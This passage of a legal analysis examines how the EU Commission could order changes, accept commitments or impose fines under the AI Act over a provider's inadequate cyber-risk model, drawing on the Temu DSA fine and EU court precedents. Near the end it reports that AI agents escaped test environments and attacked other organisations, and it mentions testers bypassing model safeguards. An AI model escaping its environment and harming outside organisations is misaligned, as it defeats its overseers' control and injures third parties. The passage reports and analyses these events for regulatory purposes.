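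Christoph suggests routinely sending requests to all signatories to establish how they meet their commitments. The Office could do this with little effort by using the first three questions in the table above. All the large providers would have to answer the same questions about one risk, correctly and by the same date, and none could take the request as an accusation. The Office could then hold dialogues only with the providers whose answers raise doubts.

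## Orders, fines and review by the EU courts

Suppose the provider's answers confirm that it never estimated how often ransomware attacks would succeed. The AI Office might want an order to redo the risk model, a fine for the inadequate original, or both. The Commission takes these decisions, and the AI Act gives it a clearer legal basis for the fine than for the order.

### What the Commission can order

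Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" measures from a provider. The request is in effect an order, because a provider that doesn't comply risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 93*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, lists three kinds of measure.

| Measure | Condition, besides being "necessary and appropriate" | Use against a poor risk model |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None | Doesn't fit: the duty to assess systemic risks is in Article 55 |
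| (b) Mitigation measures | An evaluation of the AI model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | Doubtful: a new risk model measures a risk but doesn't reduce it |
| (c) Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | None | Possible on the wording, but drastic |

Article 53 covers obligations such as technical documentation and copyright, and Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative. Under this wording, the Commission can order a company to fix its copyright policy but not its assessment of whether criminals could use its model to shut down hospitals. This gap may be a drafting mistake, but lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 without correcting it.

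The Office could cite recital 164 of the Act, which says in general terms that requests for appropriate measures should be one way to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The provider could reply that a recital can't add an article to a list of articles specified by number, and that lawmakers deliberately set stricter conditions for orders about systemic risk. The provider has the better argument, especially since refusing an order can lead to a fine.

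Article 93(1)(b), which lets the Commission require mitigation measures, is a poor basis for ordering changes to a provider's risk modelling. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, which suggests that assessment and mitigation are separate tasks. If the Office's testers got past a model's safeguards in two days, the Commission could order stronger safeguards and probably also a check that they work. An order to re-estimate how many criminal groups exist would be harder to justify.

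Under point (c), the Commission could restrict a model until the provider showed that the risk was acceptable, which would give the provider a strong reason to redo its risk model. But a restriction has to be proportionate, and the Commission would struggle to defend taking a widely used model off the market because a report lacked detail, unless it also had evidence that the model was dangerous.

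The European Commission's implementing regulation on evaluations and fines adds a power to order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can use it if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an infringement seems likely at first sight. A risk model consisting of ten pages of prose would rarely create that urgency. A provider could also challenge the power itself, because Article 101 only required the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fines.

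### Binding commitments

A provider can commit to measures even where it is unclear whether the Commission could order them. Before requesting a measure, the Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider then offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The AI Act doesn't require an evaluation of the model before the Commission does this.

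These commitments also have to concern mitigation measures, but that limit matters less because the provider consents to them. As Christoph notes, the procedure closely resembles one in EU competition law. In *Alrosa* (C-441/07 P, 2010), the Court of Justice held that companies offering commitments accept that these may go further than what the Commission could have imposed. By analogy, a provider could offer stronger safeguards together with a new risk model that shows whether they are sufficient. Offering only a new risk model would fit the wording on mitigation measures less well.

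Commitments would let the provider end the matter without a fine and give the Commission a risk model without having to prove what Article 55 requires. The Commission could reopen a closed case if the provider broke its commitments or had supplied misleading information, or if the systemic risk changed significantly. However, Article 101 does not list a broken commitment among the grounds for a fine, so the Commission might still have to prove the original infringement to impose one.

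### The four grounds for a fine

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- failed to comply with a request for information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

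The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, but a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of it. Article 101 sets the same maximum for failures to supply information or access, although Christoph gives a lower one.

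When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and must take into account commitments made under the Code. Article 101 doesn't specify whether those commitments lower or raise the fine. A signatory would argue that it deserves credit for accepting closer supervision. The Commission could answer that a company that promised state-of-the-art methods and then submitted claims without evidence knew it was breaking its commitment. The signatory's reading seems more natural, because the sentence in Article 101 that covers Code commitments also covers those offered in a structured dialogue, which lawmakers presumably wanted to reward.

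Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal request for information, including one about a risk model, restarts this period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

### A poor risk model and a misleading answer

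A misleading answer is much easier to prove than a poor risk model. Suppose the Office asks what success rate the provider assumed on the release date. The provider answers 3%, but a whistleblower sends the Office the original spreadsheet, which shows 6%. The Commission only has to compare the answer with the spreadsheet and show that the provider was at least careless. It doesn't need to establish which rate was correct or what counts as a state-of-the-art method.

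In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million under a similar rule in merger law for giving misleading information during the review of its takeover of WhatsApp.

To fine a provider for the risk model itself, the Commission would have to show what Article 55(1)(b) requires, how the provider fell short, and that it did so at least negligently. Negligence may be the easiest of these to show. In *Schenker* (C-681/11, 2013), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company can't escape a fine by showing that its lawyers had advised that its conduct was legal. A provider whose lawyers had advised that a risk model written in prose was enough would probably fail with that defence for the same reason.

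But a fine for a misleading answer punishes only the answer. The provider could pay it and go on using the same risk model.

### Why a breach of the Code is not enough

The first ground for a fine covers "the relevant provisions of this Regulation", and the Code is not part of the Regulation. According to Recital 117 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission could approve a code and give it "general validity" in the EU, but it has only confirmed that this Code is adequate. The EU courts could therefore annul a decision that found only a breach of Measure 3.3, on risk modelling.

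To act against a signatory, the Commission would have to link the poor risk model to a breach of the Act. It could argue that the provider identified cyber offence as a systemic risk but left out the steps between access to the AI model and the harm, and so never assessed the risk or its sources. The Code would be useful evidence because the signatory had accepted its definition of risk modelling. A signatory that hasn't followed the Code on risk modelling can't use it to show compliance on that point, but could still argue that it met Article 55 in another way.

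A non-signatory such as Meta has not broken a commitment, but Article 55(2) still requires it to demonstrate that its own approach is adequate. If Meta submitted nothing on cyber-attacks, the Commission could argue that this was itself an infringement, but if Meta submitted a reasoned assessment, the Commission would have to explain why it was inadequate. The duty to demonstrate compliance probably helps the Commission less in court than in a dialogue with the company, because the presumption of innocence in Article 48 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives the company the benefit of any remaining doubt about an infringement.

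### The Temu decision

The closest precedent comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks of their own. In May 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million because it had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products on its site. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults in Temu's 2024 risk assessment:

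- Temu relied on general information about online retail instead of specific evidence about its own service.
- It seriously underestimated how often customers were likely to come across illegal products.
- It did not properly assess how its own design, such as its recommendation system and its influencer programmes, could spread those products.

The Commission had strong evidence for the second fault. An independent testing organisation bought products on Temu. A very high percentage of the chargers it bought failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys were dangerous. The Commission also used customs data and Temu's replies to two formal requests for information.

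The Commission called Temu's failure to carry out proper risk assessments "a particularly serious infringement". But the fine was only around 0.4% of group revenue, according to The Next Web's *Brussels fines Temu €200M under the DSA for unsafe baby toys*, while the maximum under the Digital Services Act (DSA) is 6%. In *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, Jahangir (2026) sees the Commission's cases against other platforms, including Meta, as similarly focused on how they construct and justify their risk assessments.

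On 26 October 2026, the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct the breach. Temu will analyse the risks of its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its safeguards work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). *Kommission akzeptiert Temus DSA-Aktionsplan* (2026) points out that the Commission's announcement doesn't specify the metrics. Even after proving an infringement, the Commission does not seem to have publicly prescribed a method.

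An AI provider would largely repeat Temu's first fault if it cited general reports on AI and cybercrime but ignored its own test results. The Commission could fairly say that the provider had assessed the industry's risk instead of its own model's.

The second fault would be much harder to prove. The Commission can buy and test a hundred chargers and count how many fail, but it can't carry out a hundred ransomware attacks to check a 3% success rate. It could test the AI model and show, for example, that the model writes attack code the provider said it couldn't. That would disprove one assumption, though not the overall risk estimate.

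The third fault depends on wording in the Digital Services Act that the AI Act lacks. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess risks "diligently" and lists recommendation systems among the factors they must consider. Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act mentions only the sources of the risk. The Digital Services Act also obliges a platform in breach to submit an action plan, whereas Article 93 of the AI Act contains no clear power to make an AI provider redo its assessment.

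Whaleco Technology and Temu's parent company, PDD Holdings, have appealed against the fine on Temu (Tar and Crofts, 2026, *Temu companies appealing €200m EU fine*), so the decision may not stand in its present form. Until the court rules, it is good evidence of how the Commission thinks, but weaker evidence of the law.

### How closely the courts would check the Commission's reasoning

An AI provider could challenge an order or a fine in the EU's General Court, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Judges would decide for themselves what "assess" means in Article 55(1)(b), since that is a question of law, but would give the Commission more freedom on complex technical questions.

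In *Pfizer* (T-13/99, 2002), a drug company challenged an EU ban on an antibiotic used in animal feed. The EU feared that the antibiotic would make bacteria resistant to medicines for humans, although its own scientific committee had not found an immediate risk. The court upheld the ban, ruling that judges can't replace an authority's scientific assessment with their own and should step in only for obvious errors, misuse of power or a clear excess of discretion. But it also ruled that an authority can't act on a purely hypothetical risk, and that if it departs from its experts' opinion, it must give reasons of at least comparable scientific quality. If the Scientific Panel had told the Office that a provider's method was sound, the Commission would need equally serious evidence to reject the method.

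Under *Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P, 2005), even when review is limited, judges must check that the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes everything relevant, and supports the conclusion. The Commission had blocked a merger between a maker of drinks cartons and a maker of machines for plastic bottles because it expected the merged company to use its power in one market to dominate the other. The General Court annulled the decision, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment.

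If the Commission found a provider's 3% success rate indefensible, the court would check whether the Commission had considered the provider's contrary data, but it wouldn't estimate the rate itself. A decision that relied on one preprint and ignored six expert estimates would be at risk of annulment.

In *Tetra Laval*, the Court of Justice also held that anyone predicting the effects of a merger must consider several chains of cause and effect and work out which are most likely. This is close to risk modelling. If the Commission had an AI model withdrawn because of predicted harm, it would probably need a credible risk model of its own.

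Judges have full power over the amount of a fine and can cancel, reduce or increase it. They could, for example, agree that a provider infringed the Act but cut a €600 million fine to €100 million. In *KME* (C-389/10 P, 2011), a cartel case, the Court of Justice said that judges cannot use the Commission's discretion as a reason to skip an in-depth review of the law and the facts. *Pfizer* and *Tetra Laval* did not involve fines, so the Commission should expect closer scrutiny when it fines a provider.

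### Whether providers could foresee the duty

Under Article 49 of the Charter, nobody can be punished for something that was not an offence when they did it. The EU courts apply this principle to competition fines, and would very likely apply it to fines under the AI Act. A provider would argue that "assess and mitigate" was too vague for it to know that its risk model was illegal.

It could cite two sources in support of this. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its code of practice for general purpose AI* observed that the final Code had less detail on risk frameworks than earlier drafts and left "a lack of clarity". Carey criticised systemic risk as an uncertain legal category.

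However, the courts don't expect a law to spell out every case. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the cartel case about the Commission's fining guidelines, the Court of Justice held that foreseeability depends partly on who has to follow the rule. A rule can be foreseeable even if a company needs legal advice to understand it, and professionals must take special care. A large AI company could foresee that an assessment must cover its own model and explain how the harm could happen. It could hardly foresee that the Commission would accept simulations but not fault trees, unless the Commission had said so in advance.

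A provider could use Article 49 to challenge a fine for conduct that ended before the Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026. A provider that kept relying on the same poor risk model after that date would have a much weaker case.

### Two risk models in court

Two hypothetical providers each have a highly capable model. One sends the ten pages of prose, which rely on general reports about cybercrime, leave out the provider's own tests and skip the steps between access and harm. The other sends a fault tree with reasons for every branch, a list of assumptions and a test of what would reverse its conclusion. The Office would have preferred a simulation based on expert estimates.

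| Defence | Bare narrative | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|
| "The law names no method." | Beside the point: the complaint is about missing steps and evidence | Strong: the Act and the Code leave the choice open |
| "We couldn't have known." | Weak: an assessment obviously has to deal with the provider's own model | Strong, unless earlier guidance had ruled out fault trees |
| "This is a technical judgement." | Weak: the text records hardly any judgement that a court could respect | Strong, if the provider can explain its choice |
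| "No attack ever happened." | Fails: the duty covers possible risks, though the fine may be lower | Fails for the same reason, but the provider is unlikely to need it |
| "We followed the Code." | Fails: the provider never specified the pathways | Good evidence for a signatory. A non-signatory can argue that its work is equivalent |

The Commission would probably win against a provider that had submitted only a narrative risk assessment. Its case would be weaker if the provider's model were less capable and simple tests had already shown that the model couldn't write working attack code, because a short assessment might then be enough.

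The Commission would probably lose in court if it rejected the fault tree only because it preferred simulation. It would do better to look for a specific error in the tree. For example, the provider might have left out a route into the hospital's network that its own tests had revealed, or treated two steps as independent when one skilled AI model could manage both. The decision would then rest on that error, and the Commission would not have to show that fault trees are outdated.

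Many real cases would fall between these two. For example, a provider might state its premises in prose and test each one. The Commission would have trouble fining that provider merely for leaving out numbers, especially if the provider had signed the Code.

### No order or fine by December 2026

By December 2026 the Commission had not announced any orders under Article 93 or fines under Article 101. The companies closest to a formal case were OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments during the summer and attacked other organisations.

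In early November the Office sent both companies further questions about how many such incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Commissioner Virkkunen told reporters that requests for information always come first but that the Commission could also open investigations.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The sources also said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The case could therefore become the first test of Article 55(1)(b).

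Whatever the quality of their risk models, the companies could argue in their defence that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. Some lawyers make this argument, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If a court disagreed with the official, it could decide the case without ruling on what a risk assessment must contain.

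A decision could take a long time. The Commission took 19 months from opening proceedings against Temu to fining it. At that pace, a case opened in January 2027 would lead to a fine around August 2028.
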